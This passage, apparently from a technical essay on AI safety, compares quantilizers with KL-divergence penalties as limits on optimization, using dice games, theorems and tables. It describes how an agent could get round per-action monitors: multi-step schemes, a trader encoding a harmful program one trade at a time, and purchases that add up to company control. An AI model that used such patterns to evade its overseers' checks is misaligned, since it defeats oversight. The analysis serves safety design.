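The middle terms cancel for any number of steps. At the end, V is 1 for a kept pair, so its density ratio is 1/q = 4. For a tied pair, V is ¾, so the ratio is 3.

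V also determines how strongly the agent may select on the remaining rolls. After a 6, the agent acts as a 0.625-quantilizer on the second roll, choosing 4, 5 or 6 with probability 0.267 each and 3 with probability 0.2. After a 3, it acts as a 0.125-quantilizer, which always picks 6. The fraction is q times the density ratio so far, so after a 6 it is 0.25 × 2.5 = 0.625. The more the agent favours a first roll relative to the base policy, the less strongly it can select on the second.

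A single action can therefore exceed the limit. After a 3, the agent picks a 6 six times as often as the base policy would, although 1/q is only 4. The pair stays within the limit because the agent rolls the 3 only half as often as the base policy does, so the pair's density ratio is 0.5 × 6 = 3. A monitor that checked each action against a limit of 4 would flag this well-behaved agent and miss the twelve-step scheme described earlier. The agent must also remember the fraction left, since computing a new ¼ cutoff after a 6 would allow a density ratio of 2.5 × 4 = 10.

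### What counts as the whole when the world is random

In the dice game the agent chooses every face, so it controls the whole trajectory. In most environments the trajectory also depends on responses that the agent can't predict. The agent could then apply the cutoff to trajectories as they turn out, to plans fixed in advance, or to policies.

Ranking trajectories by their actual outcomes favors lucky ones. Suppose the base policy takes a sure 4.5 points half the time and a gamble the other half, and the gamble gives 10 points one time in five and otherwise nothing. The winning gambles make up exactly the best tenth of all trajectories, so an agent that copies the actions in that tenth will always gamble. It averages 2 points, less than the base policy's 3.25.

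*The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* (Goschin, Weinstein and Littman, 2013) studies the same effect in a standard search algorithm. The cross-entropy method repeatedly draws a batch of candidate solutions, scores them, and shifts its sampling towards the percentage with the highest scores. When the scores are noisy, this procedure optimizes a quantile (the score that a solution beats some fixed percentage of the time) instead of expected utility. A top-tenth cutoff favors the gamble because it depends only on the 90th percentile, which is 10 points for the gamble and 4.5 for the alternative.

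Copying lucky trajectories also breaks the 1/q limit. For example, a salesperson might have a daily target. On one day in five, enough customers come in that any behaviour meets the target. On the other days, the only way to meet it is to lie to a customer, which the base policy does one time in sixteen. The base policy therefore lies on 5% of all days and meets the target on 20% + 5% = 25% of them. If we take the days when it met the target as the top quarter, a fifth of them involve a lie, which is 4 times the base rate, as the limit for q = ¼ allows.

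But an agent can't draw a day from this set, because it doesn't decide how many customers come in. For each kind of day, the most it can do is copy what the base policy did on days of that kind that met the target. On slow days, that means always lying. It lies on 80% of days, 16 times the base rate.

The step-by-step rule fails because the middle terms no longer cancel. The agent's action moves V to one value, and then the environment moves it to another before the next action. When the environment's response is disappointing, V falls, so the next action's ratio has a smaller denominator and the agent selects harder.

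Fixing the plan in advance avoids this problem. The agent ranks complete lists of actions by expected utility, draws one from the top fraction q, and follows it whatever happens. For any given list, the environment's responses have the same probabilities under this agent as under a base policy that also draws its list in advance. These probabilities cancel when the two are compared, so no trajectory becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under that base policy.

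A human isn't a base policy of that kind, because humans react to what they see. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road on one trip in ten, and a human driver brakes on exactly those trips. One in ten recordings of the driver's actions then contains braking. An agent that replays a random recording on a new trip hits a pedestrian with probability 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%, although the human never does. Since the human's rate is zero, no multiple of it can bound the agent's rate. Fixed plans work well when the environment doesn't respond until the agent has finished, as when a language model writes one complete response to a prompt.

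Policies can react, because a policy specifies an action for every history. The agent draws a policy from the top fraction q of a base distribution over policies, ranked by expected utility, and follows it to the end. Write γ(π) for the base probability of policy π, Q(π) for the quantilizer's, and P(τ | π) for the chance that π produces trajectory τ in this environment. Since Q(π) ≤ γ(π)/q for every policy,

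Σ Q(π)P(τ | π) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(π)P(τ | π).

The left side is the probability that the agent produces τ, and the sum on the right is the probability that the base distribution produces it. The limit holds for every trajectory, however random the environment is. The agent can also carry out the policy it draws.

### Which policies does the base distribution contain?

The base policy's action probabilities don't determine the base distribution over policies. Suppose a light comes on, red or green with equal probability, and a person presses a left or right button with equal probability regardless of the colour. The agent scores a point for pressing left on red or right on green.

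The person might choose a button separately for each colour. The four possible policies are then equally likely, and a ¼-quantilizer picks the one that always scores, averaging 1 point. Alternatively, the person might be one of two equally likely types, one who always presses left and one who always presses right. Both types average half a point, so quantilizing gains nothing for any q. We can't tell these cases apart from records in which each person presses only once.

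Even when the person decides separately for each colour, selecting among policies can waste most of the selection. Suppose one of 100 colours will come on, and each has its own correct button. A policy's score is the share of the 100 colours for which it gives the correct press. Scores average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, so a ½-quantilizer raises the average only to about 0.54, because most of its selection goes to presses for colours that never come on. An agent that always pressed the correct button would score 1, yet each of its trajectories (one colour and one press) would be only twice as likely as under the base policy.

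So a designer could drop the ranking of policies and choose the policy with the highest expected utility among those that make no trajectory more than 1/q times as likely. The agent can enforce this limit by tracking the fraction left, as in the dice game. The fraction starts at q, and the agent multiplies it by the density ratio of each action it takes, never letting it rise above 1. The environment's responses leave the fraction unchanged. The trajectory's density ratio is the final fraction divided by q, so it is at most 1/q.

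In the lights example, an agent with q = ½ presses the correct button, which raises its fraction to 1 and uses up its allowance. The salesperson with q = ¼ still has a fraction of ¼ on a slow day, so it may lie at most 4 × 1/16 = ¼ of the time. Over all days it lies on 20% of them, which is 4 times the base rate, as intended. In a world without randomness, this agent is the same as the whole-trajectory quantilizer. In a random world, finding the best way to use the fraction is harder than ordinary planning, because the value of a situation depends on how much of the fraction remains.

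### Gains over many steps

Suppose an agent plays T separate games, and the proxy utility is its total score. In each game, the base policy's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The top tenth of a normal distribution averages 1.755 standard deviations above its mean, so a per-step quantilizer with q = 0.1 raises the expected total by 1.755 × T over the base policy.

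Good and bad scores partly cancel over T independent games, so the total has a standard deviation of only √T. A whole-trajectory quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore gains 1.755 × √T. The last column below shows a per-step quantilizer with its cutoff raised to 0.1^(1/T), so that it also makes no trajectory more than 10 times as likely as under the base distribution.

| Games | Per-step, q = 0.1 | Whole trajectory, q = 0.1 | Per-step, q = 0.1^(1/T) |
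|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| 12 | 21.1 | 6.1 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 175.5 | 17.6 | 5.5 |

The right reading of the table depends on the hidden cost. If the total is the sum of a separate cost for each game, then the per-step agent with q = 0.1 has an expected cost of at most 10 times the base policy's, as the previous section showed. The whole-trajectory agent has the same limit but gains a tenth as much over 100 games.

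In this case, the whole-trajectory agent uses far less than its allowance. If an option scores 3 standard deviations above average in one of the 100 games, the whole-trajectory agent takes it only about 1.6 times as often as the base policy does, while the per-step agent takes it 10 times as often. So a designer who knows that costs add up in this way gives up a lot of proxy utility by selecting among whole trajectories, but also raises any hidden cost by much less than per-step selection would.

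If the cost belongs to the sequence as a whole, the per-step agent with q = 0.1 has no useful limit, because it can make a sequence of 100 choices 10^100 times as likely. The agents in the last two columns have the same limit, so comparing them is fair. Of these two, the whole-trajectory agent gains more than three times as much over 100 games, because it can accept a poor result in one game if the others make up for it, as with (3, 6) on the dice.

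This calculation is consistent with MIRI's remark that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Selecting among whole sequences keeps the guarantee but gains only 1.755/√T per game, which shrinks towards zero as the number of games T grows. Selecting in each game avoids this, but the guarantee then depends on an assumption about costs.

That assumption can fail in ways that are hard to see in advance. AI safety researchers have discussed an extreme case in which an agent buys or sells one share every minute, and another computer records each trade as a 0 or a 1 and eventually runs the resulting file as a program. Suppose the base policy buys or sells with equal probability, and the agent's score happens to favour the trades that spell out some harmful 1,000-bit program. A per-step ½-quantilizer would write that program every time. Each trade would be only twice as likely as under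 the base policy, so someone who assumed that costs add up would conclude that the agent was at most twice as costly as the base policy. A whole-trajectory ½-quantilizer would write the program with probability at most 2^(−999).

An agent that ranked its trades by profit would have no particular reason to write such a program. The example shows only that a pattern can be harmful even when none of its parts are. More plausible patterns include a series of small purchases that adds up to control of a company, or a series of harmless questions whose answers together reveal a secret.

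The whole-trajectory limit applies to beneficial patterns too. Suppose a research project needs twenty decisions to go right, and the base policy independently gets each one right half the time, so it completes the project about once in a million tries. A whole-trajectory quantilizer with q = 0.01 completes it at most about once in 10,000 tries, while a per-step ½-quantilizer that can tell which decisions are right always completes it. The same compounding makes both this project and the twelve-step scheme possible, and the 1/q limit restricts both. Quantilizing whole trajectories is therefore a poor way to get results far beyond what the base policy achieves.

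### Choosing a unit between one step and everything

A designer can also quantilize over units longer than one action but shorter than the whole trajectory. If harm can depend on how the orders within a day combine, but the days don't affect each other, the agent can quantilize over whole days, and the additive proof applies to the days. In the example with 100 games, ten blocks of ten games would gain 10 × 1.755 × √10, or about 55.5 standard deviations, compared with 17.6 for whole-trajectory selection and 175.5 for per-step selection. The tenfold limit covers any harm that stays within one block.

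In online discussions of this idea, some AI safety researchers have proposed that an assistant quantilize over short manoeuvres and rank them by how promising the user would consider the resulting situation. In chess, the assistant would look for a few moves leading to a position that the user would judge to be good but would need luck to reach. Repeating this throughout the game would produce play well above the user's level but below that of an unrestricted chess program.

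Critics objected that the limit weakens with every repetition, and that a stronger player could steer through positions that the user misjudges. The proposal's defenders replied that the assistant aims only at the user's judgment at the end of each manoeuvre, not at a distant goal of its own. This reduces the danger of a long scheme but does not answer the objection about repetition.

There is a partial answer if the base policy is reliable everywhere. Suppose that, from every situation the assistant could reach, the user would cause some disaster during the next manoeuvre with probability at most ε. An assistant that quantilizes each manoeuvre causes one with probability at most ε/q per manoeuvre, and at most Nε/q over N of them. With ε at one in a million and q = 0.01, the total risk over a thousand manoeuvres is at most 10%. The bound grows with N but doesn't compound, because it holds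 whichever situations the assistant gets into. But the base policy must be reliable in every situation, including those no human has been in, which is a much stronger requirement than behaving well in ordinary situations.

### Getting a base distribution over policies

A designer who wants to quantilize over policies rarely has a base distribution over policies. Carey's theory is about policies, for example, but in his experiments he had only recordings of episodes, and he trained networks on the best of them to predict the demonstrator's action in each state.

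This departs from the theory in two ways. Ranking episodes by realized score selects for luck as well as skill wherever chance affects the score. And copying actions one state at a time doesn't reproduce a distribution over whole episodes if the network's input is only the current state. For example, in the dice game, each roll in the top quarter of pairs is a 6 with probability 0.417. A network that learned these probabilities without the first face as input would choose the two faces independently and roll a double six with probability 0.417² ≈ 0.174. That is 6.25 times the base rate, which exceeds the limit of 4. The network would also sometimes roll (3, 3), which isn't in the top quarter.

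Carey's Hopper agents also differed in how they chose actions. For each joint of the simulated robot, a network predicted whether the demonstrator would move it one way, move it the other way, or leave it alone, and the agent took the average of those predictions as its action. If half of the demonstrators pushed a joint forwards and half pushed it backwards, the agent would hold it still, which none of them did. Averaging can therefore produce actions with a base probability of zero, which the 1/q limit rules out.

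Carey's results don't follow the theory closely. Of the three tasks, only the pinball game had hidden effects that could lower the true score but never raise it, which is the condition for the guarantee. He therefore expected quantilizing to work best there, but it worked best on Hopper. A shortage of data may be part of the reason, since keeping the top 1% of 380 pinball episodes leaves about four to learn from.

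A designer who can run the base policy in simulation has a better option. If the policy makes its random choices with a random-number generator, fixing the generator's starting number (its seed) also fixes how the policy responds to every history. Each seed then defines one policy, so drawing seeds at random gives a base distribution over policies. The designer can run each seed many times against different random environments, average the scores, and choose from the best fraction q. The result depends on how the generator supplies its numbers. If it gives the same number at a given step whatever the agent has seen, a simulated person presses the same button on red as on green. This produces the two types from the example above, and quantilizing gains nothing. If the program computes each number from both the seed and the history, the agent decides separately for every history, but quantilizing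 then wastes selection on situations that never arise, as with the 100 lights.

### Finding a rare plan

Sampling takes more compute as q shrinks. On average, it takes 1/q draws from the base distribution to find one policy in the top fraction q. That means sampling a hundred complete policies for q = 0.01 and a million for q = 10^(−6).

The agent also needs to run each policy several times, or it will again select for luck. Suppose that, in the choice between the sure 4.5 points and the gamble, half of the policies in the base distribution always gamble and half never do. If the agent scores each policy on a single run, its top tenth consists entirely of gamblers. With ten runs per policy, a gambler needs at least five wins to beat 4.5, which happens about 3.3% of the time, so gamblers make up about 16% of the top tenth. With 100 runs they practically disappear. At q = 0.01, running 100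 policies 100 times each takes 10,000 simulated episodes for one decision. More are needed if the policies are closer in value or the environment is noisier.

Generating a good plan directly would avoid drawing so many bad ones, but the designer then needs another way to check the limit. AI safety researchers have suggested a game between two systems for this. A referee shows a bettor some behaviour that came from either the agent or the base distribution, with equal probability. If the bettor bets on the agent, it wins 1 when it is right and loses 1/q when it is wrong. Its average profit from betting on trajectory τ is then proportional to

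P(τ) − γ(τ)/q,

where P(τ) is the agent's probability of producing τ. This is positive exactly when the agent makes τ more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does. Training the agent to leave the bettor no profitable bets therefore pushes it towards the whole-trajectory limit, provided that the bettor sees complete trajectories.

In practice, the bettor can enforce the limit only against patterns it can learn. A trader's harmful program would look like random purchases and sales to most bettors. The game is also weak against rare disasters. If the agent takes a catastrophic action once in a million episodes and the base policy never does, the density ratio is infinite, but the bettor will probably never see an example during training.

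## Why KL penalties split over time and quantile cutoffs do not

The whole-trajectory quantilizer can act one step at a time, but only if it keeps track of how much of its fraction is left. An agent penalized for KL divergence from the base policy doesn't need to, because it can follow one rule at every step and end up with the same policy it would have chosen by comparing complete trajectories at the start. But it lacks the quantilizer's limit on how much more likely rare events can become than under the base policy.

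### The chain rule

A trajectory's density ratio is a product with one factor per action, so its logarithm is a sum:

log [P(τ)/γ(τ)] = log [Q(a₁ | h₁)/γ(a₁ | h₁)] + … + log [Q(a_T | h_T)/γ(a_T | h_T)].

Now average both sides over the trajectories the agent produces, which turns the left side into the KL divergence over complete trajectories. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Among trajectories that pass through a given history hₜ, the average of the term for step t is the KL divergence of the agent's action probabilities at hₜ. Writing KL(hₜ) for that number,

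KL over trajectories = E[KL(h₁) + KL(h₂) + … + KL(h_T)],

where the average runs over the histories that the agent itself reaches. This is the chain rule, and it holds for every policy, whatever rule produced it.

The whole-trajectory ¼-quantilizer in the dice game makes a good test. Its first roll has a KL divergence of 0.539. The KL divergence of its second roll depends on the first face:

| First face | Probability | KL of the second roll | Product |
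|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.417 | 0.412 | 0.172 |
| 5 | 0.306 | 0.702 | 0.214 |
| 4 | 0.194 | 1.109 | 0.216 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 1.792 | 0.149 |

The products add up to 0.751, for a total of 1.290. Calculating from the complete pairs gives the same total. The agent produces a pair with density ratio 4 two-thirds of the time and a pair with density ratio 3 the rest of the time, and ⅔ log 4 + ⅓ log 3 = 1.290.

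The max-divergence has no such rule. The largest density ratio is 2.5 on the first roll and 6 on the second, which multiply to 15, yet no pair of rolls has a ratio above 4. The two maxima lie on different paths, because the ratio of 6 occurs only after a first roll of 3. The log ratio of a path is the sum of the log ratios of its steps. KL averages this sum over paths, so it equals the sum of the average for each step. The max-divergence takes the maximum over paths, which can be less than the sum of the maxima for each step.

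### Exponential tilting and its value

Suppose an agent makes one choice and maximizes

Σ Q(a)U(a) − (1/β) KL(Q, γ).

The parameter β sets how cheaply the agent can depart from the base distribution. Each unit of KL divergence (a *nat*, when the logarithms are natural) costs 1/β points of proxy utility. The best strategy is the exponential tilting introduced earlier,

Q*(a) = γ(a) exp(βU(a))/Z, where Z = Σ γ(a) exp(βU(a)).

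To prove this, take logarithms in the definition of Q* to get U(a) = (1/β) log [Q*(a)/γ(a)] + (1/β) log Z. Substituting this for U(a) in the agent's objective gives, for any strategy Q,

Σ Q(a)U(a) − (1/β) KL(Q, γ) = (1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(Q, Q*).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on Q. The second is a KL divergence with a minus sign, so it is at most zero, and it is zero only when Q = Q*. The value of the choice, net of the penalty, is therefore

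(1/β) log E[exp(βU)],

with the average taken under the base distribution. For a single die and β = 1, the tilted agent averages 5.43, has a KL divergence of 0.77 and so has a value of 4.66. As β falls to 0 the value approaches the base average of 3.5, and as β grows it approaches 6, the best that the base distribution offers.

*Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023) treats the limit on KL divergence as either a penalty or a constraint. It describes the resulting policy as a pseudo-posterior, with the base policy as the prior and the exponential of the return as the evidence.

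### The same policy, one step at a time

For a sequence of choices, let W(h) be the value of being at history h. At the end of a trajectory, W is the proxy utility U(τ). Before that, work backwards:

W(h) = (1/β) log Σ γ(a | h) exp(βW(h, a)),

and choose each action with probability

Q(a | h) = γ(a | h) exp(β[W(h, a) − W(h)]).

Multiply these probabilities along a trajectory. Every intermediate W appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

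Q(τ) = γ(τ) exp(β[U(τ) − W(start)]).

This is the tilted distribution over complete trajectories. When the agent makes every choice, tilting each step and tilting the whole trajectory give the same policy, with the same β throughout.

In the dice game, the points from the first roll add the same constant to every option on the second, and this constant cancels out of the tilting formula. The agent therefore tilts both rolls the same way, whatever the first roll is. With β at about 0.91, it picks a 6 on each roll with probability 0.60.

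The recursion also shows that an agent should value its later steps by assuming its own future behaviour and subtracting the KL penalty. In the earlier choice between a sure 4.2 points and a die roll, the base policy takes each option half the time. At β = 1, the die is worth 4.66, which is the 5.43 the tilted agent will average on the roll minus the KL penalty it will incur there. The agent therefore rolls with probability 0.61. Tilting the seven complete trajectories (the sure points and the six faces) gives the same probability.

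With a KL penalty, the agent's distribution also doesn't depend on how the designer divides up a choice. An agent that picks a number from 000 to 999 has the same tilted distribution whether it picks the number whole or digit by digit, because the recursion multiplies out to the same result. With quantile cutoffs, picking digit by digit changed the outcome from a random number in the top hundred to 999 every time.

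### When the world is random

Chance events need different treatment, because the agent can't make them more likely. The environment's probabilities cancel out of the KL divergence, so the penalty covers only the agent's choices. At a chance event, the agent takes a plain average:

W(h, a) = Σ P(o | h, a) W(h, a, o),

where o is the environment's response. It tilts only when it is about to act.

An agent that also tilted the probabilities of chance events would act as if it could make good luck more likely by accepting a larger KL penalty. In the earlier example, the agent chooses between a sure 4.5 points and a gamble that pays 10 points one time in five, and the base policy picks each option half the time. The gamble is worth 2 points on average, so an agent with β = 1 that tilts only its own choice gambles with probability 1/(1 + e^2.5), or about 8%. If it also tilts the outcome of the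 gamble, it values the gamble at log(0.8 + 0.2e^10), or about 8.4 points, and gambles about 98% of the time.

Tilting a set of recorded trajectories by exp(βU) and then imitating the result is the same mistake as quantilizing trajectories by their realized score. When the world is random, whole-trajectory tilting has to mean choosing the policy with the highest expected utility minus KL penalty. The recursion that averages over chance events finds that policy.

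### What fails to split under a cutoff

The logarithms of density ratios add up for both KL penalties and quantilizers, so this additivity doesn't explain the difference between the two kinds of agent. For example, a per-step ½-quantilizer has a KL divergence of log 2 on each roll and, by the chain rule, 2 log 2 = log 4 on the pair.

Tilting gives a pair of faces the weight exp(β(a₁ + a₂)), which equals exp(βa₁) × exp(βa₂), so each roll can be weighted separately. A cutoff gives a pair weight 1 if its sum is high enough and 0 if it isn't, and this weight doesn't factor. For example, (4, 6) and (6, 4) are in the top quarter and (4, 4) isn't, but any rule that chose the allowed faces for each roll separately would also allow (4, 4) if it allowed the other two.

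Because of this, what a whole-trajectory quantilizer should do after one event can depend on what would have followed a different one. Suppose the rules change so that a first roll of 1 earns 100 extra points. The top quarter now consists of the six pairs that start with a 1, together with (6, 6), (6, 5) and (5, 6). After rolling a 6, the quantilizer picks 5 or 6 with equal probability. Under the old rules it would also have picked 4 and sometimes 3, even though nothing that can happen after a 6 has changed. The distribution of a tilted agent's second roll after a 6 does not change, because the recursion depends only on what can still happen.

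### The quantilizer's value as a tail mean

A quantilizer's expected proxy utility is the average of the best fraction q of utilities under the base distribution. Finance has a name for this quantity, the *average value at risk*, also called conditional value at risk or expected shortfall, though there it usually describes the average of the worst outcomes. With q = 1 − α, it is

(1/(1 − α)) × the integral of the quantile function from α to 1,

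where the quantile function at u gives the utility that a share u of outcomes fall at or below. When the cutoff divides a tied group, the integral counts the right share of it, so the formula agrees with the quantilizer exactly.

The best-quarter mean of the sum of two dice is 10.11. Applying the best-quarter mean to each roll instead gives 5.67 per die, or 11.33 in total, and applying the best-half mean to each roll gives 10. Neither matches the value of the single cut, and no other fixed fraction applied to both rolls will match it in general, because the gap between the nested and single tail means depends on the shape of the distribution. The exponential value nests exactly. At β = 1 it is 4.66 for one die and 9.33 for the pair, whether one computes it on the sum or roll by roll.

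### The uniqueness theorem

A theorem from mathematical finance rules out most other rules that might keep the quantilizer's protection and still split over time. In *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, Kupper and Schachermayer (2009) studied how to assign a single value now to an uncertain amount that becomes known in stages. For a soft optimizer, the uncertain amount is the proxy utility of a trajectory drawn from the base policy, the stages are the base policy's successive choices, and the value is the agent's expected proxy utility minus its penalty.

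They required the following, restated here for an agent that wants high scores:

- The value of an amount that is certain to be zero is zero, and raising some outcomes never lowers the value.
- Adding a certain number of points to every outcome adds that number to the value (*cash invariance*).
- A bonus that arrives with some positive probability, with nothing otherwise, is worth more than zero (*relevance*).
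- The value depends only on the probabilities of the final outcomes, and not on when the uncertainty resolves (*law invariance*).
- Valuing an amount directly gives the same answer as first working out its value at a later stage and then valuing that (*time consistency*).

The only values that satisfy all of these conditions are (1/β) log E[exp(βU)], with the same β at every stage, the mean (β = 0), and the maximum (β = ∞). Negative β also qualifies, but it weights bad outcomes more heavily, so it doesn't describe an agent that improves on the base distribution. The minimum (β = −∞) fails the relevance condition.

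The theorem assumes that every stage brings a fresh random number from a continuous range. Other rules may be consistent in a particular small game. Kupper and Schachermayer also assumed an infinite sequence of stages, but Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, proved that two are enough. So the restriction applies even to a problem as short as the dice game, if each roll has a continuous range of results.

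The whole-trajectory quantilizer's tail mean meets every condition except time consistency. The per-step quantilizer's nested tail mean is time consistent and violates only law invariance. For example, a 0.1-quantilizer picking a number from 000 to 999 averages 949.5 if it picks the whole number at once and 999 if it picks digit by digit, although the base distribution over numbers is the same.

Beiglböck and colleagues relax the theorem's assumption of law invariance by letting the value depend on the timing of information as well as on the probabilities of the outcomes. Under a mild continuity condition, the time-consistent values are then exactly those built backwards from one-stage values, each of which may follow a different law-invariant rule. This family includes the per-step quantilizer and the recursion that tilts choices and averages chance events, since that recursion uses a different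 rule for each kind of stage. The exponential form is therefore special only if the way a choice is divided into stages shouldn't matter. There is good reason to think it shouldn't for a soft optimizer, because the division often depends on how the designer happened to describe the task.

Another option is to drop cash invariance. Kupper and Schachermayer showed that, under some continuity conditions, the remaining possibilities are certainty equivalents, which transform each outcome by an increasing function u, average the results, and transform back. If u(x) = x² on positive scores, an even chance of 0 or 8 is worth 5.7, so it is preferred to a sure 5. If both options come with 10 points already earned, the gamble is worth 14.6 and the sure option 15, so the preference reverses. An agent with these preferences has to know its score so far to act. *Law-invariant BSDEs and dynamic risk measures*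 (2026) gives a continuous-time version, in which u can also change over time.

The same restriction applies to penalties. In *Law invariant risk measures and information divergences*, Lacker (2015) matched each convex, law-invariant value with a measure of distance from the base distribution. The value is the maximum, over all strategies, of expected utility minus this distance. The exponential value corresponds to KL divergence. Lacker showed that, subject to a continuity condition, a value is time consistent when its distance obeys a chain rule, and concluded that KL divergence is the only such distance that does, up to a constant multiple.

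In this scheme, a quantilizer's distance is 0 for a strategy that respects the 1/q limit and infinite for one that doesn't. In the dice game with q = ¼, this distance breaks the chain rule in both directions. The whole-trajectory quantilizer has distance 0 over pairs of rolls, but after a 3 it picks a 6 six times as often as the base policy, so its distance on the second roll is infinite. Two separate ¼-quantilizers have distance 0 on each roll, but together they produce a double six 16 times as often as the base policy, so their distance over pairs is infinite.

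### The counterpart for planning

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, reached a similar result for a different kind of agent. In a Markov decision process, the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. The usual way to plan is dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end and keeps only the best action in each state. The researchers found that the only features of the total reward an agent can maximize exactly this way are the mean and the exponential value, or any increasing function of either.

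Unlike a soft optimizer, their agent has no base policy, and the randomness comes from the environment. Its recursion therefore takes a maximum over actions and tilts chance events, whereas a KL-penalized agent should tilt its actions and leave chance events alone. The theorem doesn't apply directly to quantilizers, but its proof helps explain why tail means are hard to plan for step by step.

The proof uses two properties that any such feature must have. Translation means that adding the same guaranteed reward to two options must not reverse their ranking, because the planner ignores rewards already received. Independence means that mixing each of two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, must not change their ranking. The planner needs this because it decides what to do in one state without considering the others.

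Tail means satisfy translation but not independence. Suppose one option gives a sure 5 points and another gives an even chance of 0 or 9. The mean of the best half of outcomes is 5 for the first and 9 for the second, so the gamble ranks higher. If there is also an even chance that the game is cancelled, with a score of 0, the first option scores 5 half the time and its best-half mean is still 5. The second scores 9 a quarter of the time, and its best-half mean falls to 4.5. The sure option now ranks higher, although cancellation affects both options equally.

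The theorem assumes a fixed number of steps, no discounting of later rewards, and a feature that changes only slightly when the reward distribution changes slightly. Quantiles fail the last condition, so the theorem doesn't cover them, but they also violate independence. With discounting, an agent that maximizes the exponential value has to change the parameter of that value from step to step.

A planner can avoid this restriction by tracking more information. If the state includes the reward accumulated so far, an agent can maximize a tail mean by dynamic programming, though this takes much more computation. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) gives examples of objectives beyond expected utility that its method can optimize when the number of steps is finite. The remaining fraction in a whole-trajectory quantilizer is the same kind of extra information.

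In *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025) used a method for risk-averse agents that takes less computation. They computed the optimal policy for every value of the exponential parameter and used the best of these policies as an approximate answer to the tail-mean problem. They considered nesting tail means a poor substitute because the nested quantity is usually far from the one the designer wanted and is hard to interpret.

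### Penalties and budgets

Two designs limit KL divergence, and they behave differently over time. Under a fixed penalty, each unit of KL divergence is penalized by 1/β, and the total has no fixed limit. Under a fixed budget, the total may not exceed K, and the agent does as well as it can within that limit.

For a single plan made at the start, the two designs give the same kind of policy. The agent with a budget picks the β at which tilting uses up exactly K, and tilts with that β from then on. For any β, the identity for tilting shows that a strategy with KL divergence at most K has expected utility of at most

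(1/β) log E[exp(βU)] + K/β.

The smallest value of this expression over all β is the most that the agent can get. In finance, the corresponding quantity for bad outcomes is the *entropic value at risk*. In the dice game with K = log 4, the smallest value is 10.71, at β of about 0.91, and it equals the tilted agent's average sum.

The designs differ when the agent recalculates its plan after the first roll. An agent with a fixed penalty finds the same β and the same plan for the second roll. An agent that gives itself a fresh budget of log 4 for the second roll recalculates β as about 2.16 and picks a 6 with probability 0.88 instead of 0.60. It averages 11.22 over the two rolls, and its total KL divergence is log 8, although each plan it makes stays within log 4. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) states the general condition that the exponential value is time consistent if its parameter stays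 constant.

The agent could avoid this by subtracting the KL divergence it has already used, or by keeping the β it started with. Either method works only if someone fixed the total at the start, which requires knowing roughly how long the task will last. In the earlier example of T separate games, the base policy's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Tilting raises the average score in each game by β and adds β²/2 to the KL divergence. With a fixed β, both the total gain and the total KL divergence grow in proportion to T. With a fixed total KL divergence K, β has to shrink to √(2K/T), and the total gain is √(2KT).

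With K = log 10 and 100 games, the gain is about 21.5 standard deviations, compared with 17.6 for the whole-trajectory 0.1-quantilizer and 175.5 for the per-step one. A fixed penalty is closer to per-step quantilizing in how much optimization it allows over a long task, even though it passes every test of consistency.

### The price: rare events

The dice game is a small example of how much more likely a rare outcome can become under a KL limit than under the quantilizer's limit. Suppose again that a double six has a hidden cost of 36.

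| Agent | Average sum | KL divergence | Largest density ratio | Expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step, q = ½ | 10.00 | 1.39 | 4 | 4 |
| Whole trajectory, q = ¼ | 10.11 | 1.29 | 4 | 4 |
| Tilted, KL = log 4 | 10.71 | 1.39 | 13 | 13 |
| Per-step, q = ¼ | 11.33 | 2.31 | 16 | 16 |

The tilted agent gets the highest average sum possible for its KL divergence by making a double six 13 times as likely as it was. The two agents that limit this ratio to 4 make a double six 4 times as likely. Lowering the tilted agent's ratio to 4 would require reducing β to about 0.34, and its average sum would fall to 8.87, well below the quantilizers' averages.

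The gap widens as events get rarer. Let p be the base probability of some event and P its probability under the agent. If we look only at whether the event happens, we discard information, which can't increase the KL divergence. So an agent with total KL divergence at most K satisfies

P log(P/p) + (1 − P) log[(1 − P)/(1 − p)] ≤ K.

The terms P log P and (1 − P) log(1 − P) together are never less than −log 2, and −(1 − P) log(1 − p) is never negative. Dropping the latter and rearranging gives

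P ≤ (K + log 2)/log(1/p).

The right side falls only logarithmically as the event gets rarer. For K = log 10 and an event with base probability one in a million, it is 0.22. Solving the exact inequality gives a maximum of 0.20, so an agent with this KL budget can cause the event with probability one in five. A 0.1-quantilizer, whose KL divergence can also be as large as log 10, causes it with probability at most one in 100,000.

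| Base probability | Most under a 0.1-quantilizer | Most under a KL budget of log 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.01 | 0.43 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.00001 | 0.20 |
| 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.09 |

The last row corresponds to the twelve-step scheme. These values are the maximums that the limits allow, and the agent reaches them only if the event has a high enough proxy utility. A fixed penalty sets no such maximum. Making an event of base probability p certain incurs a penalty of log(1/p)/β points, which at β = 1 is 13.8 points for a one-in-a-million event and 27.6 for the twelve-step scheme. An agent that expects a reward of a million for completing the scheme will therefore accept the penalty.

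For ordinary harms, a KL limit does much better. The identity for tilting still holds if we replace the proxy utility by a hidden cost c, and it gives, for any positive number s,

E_Q[c] ≤ (1/s)(K + log E[exp(sc)]),

where the average on the right is under the base distribution. If the cost has a normal distribution under the base policy with standard deviation σ, the best choice of s shows that the agent's expected cost is at most σ√(2K) above the base policy's. For K = log 10 this is 2.15σ. The most that a 0.1-quantilizer could add is 1.755σ, so the two limits are comparable. The bound becomes useless when the cost is enormous and very rare, because the average of exp(sc) is then enormous too. A KL limit is a reasonable protection against many small mistakes and a poor one against a catastrophe.

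### KL limits over long sequences

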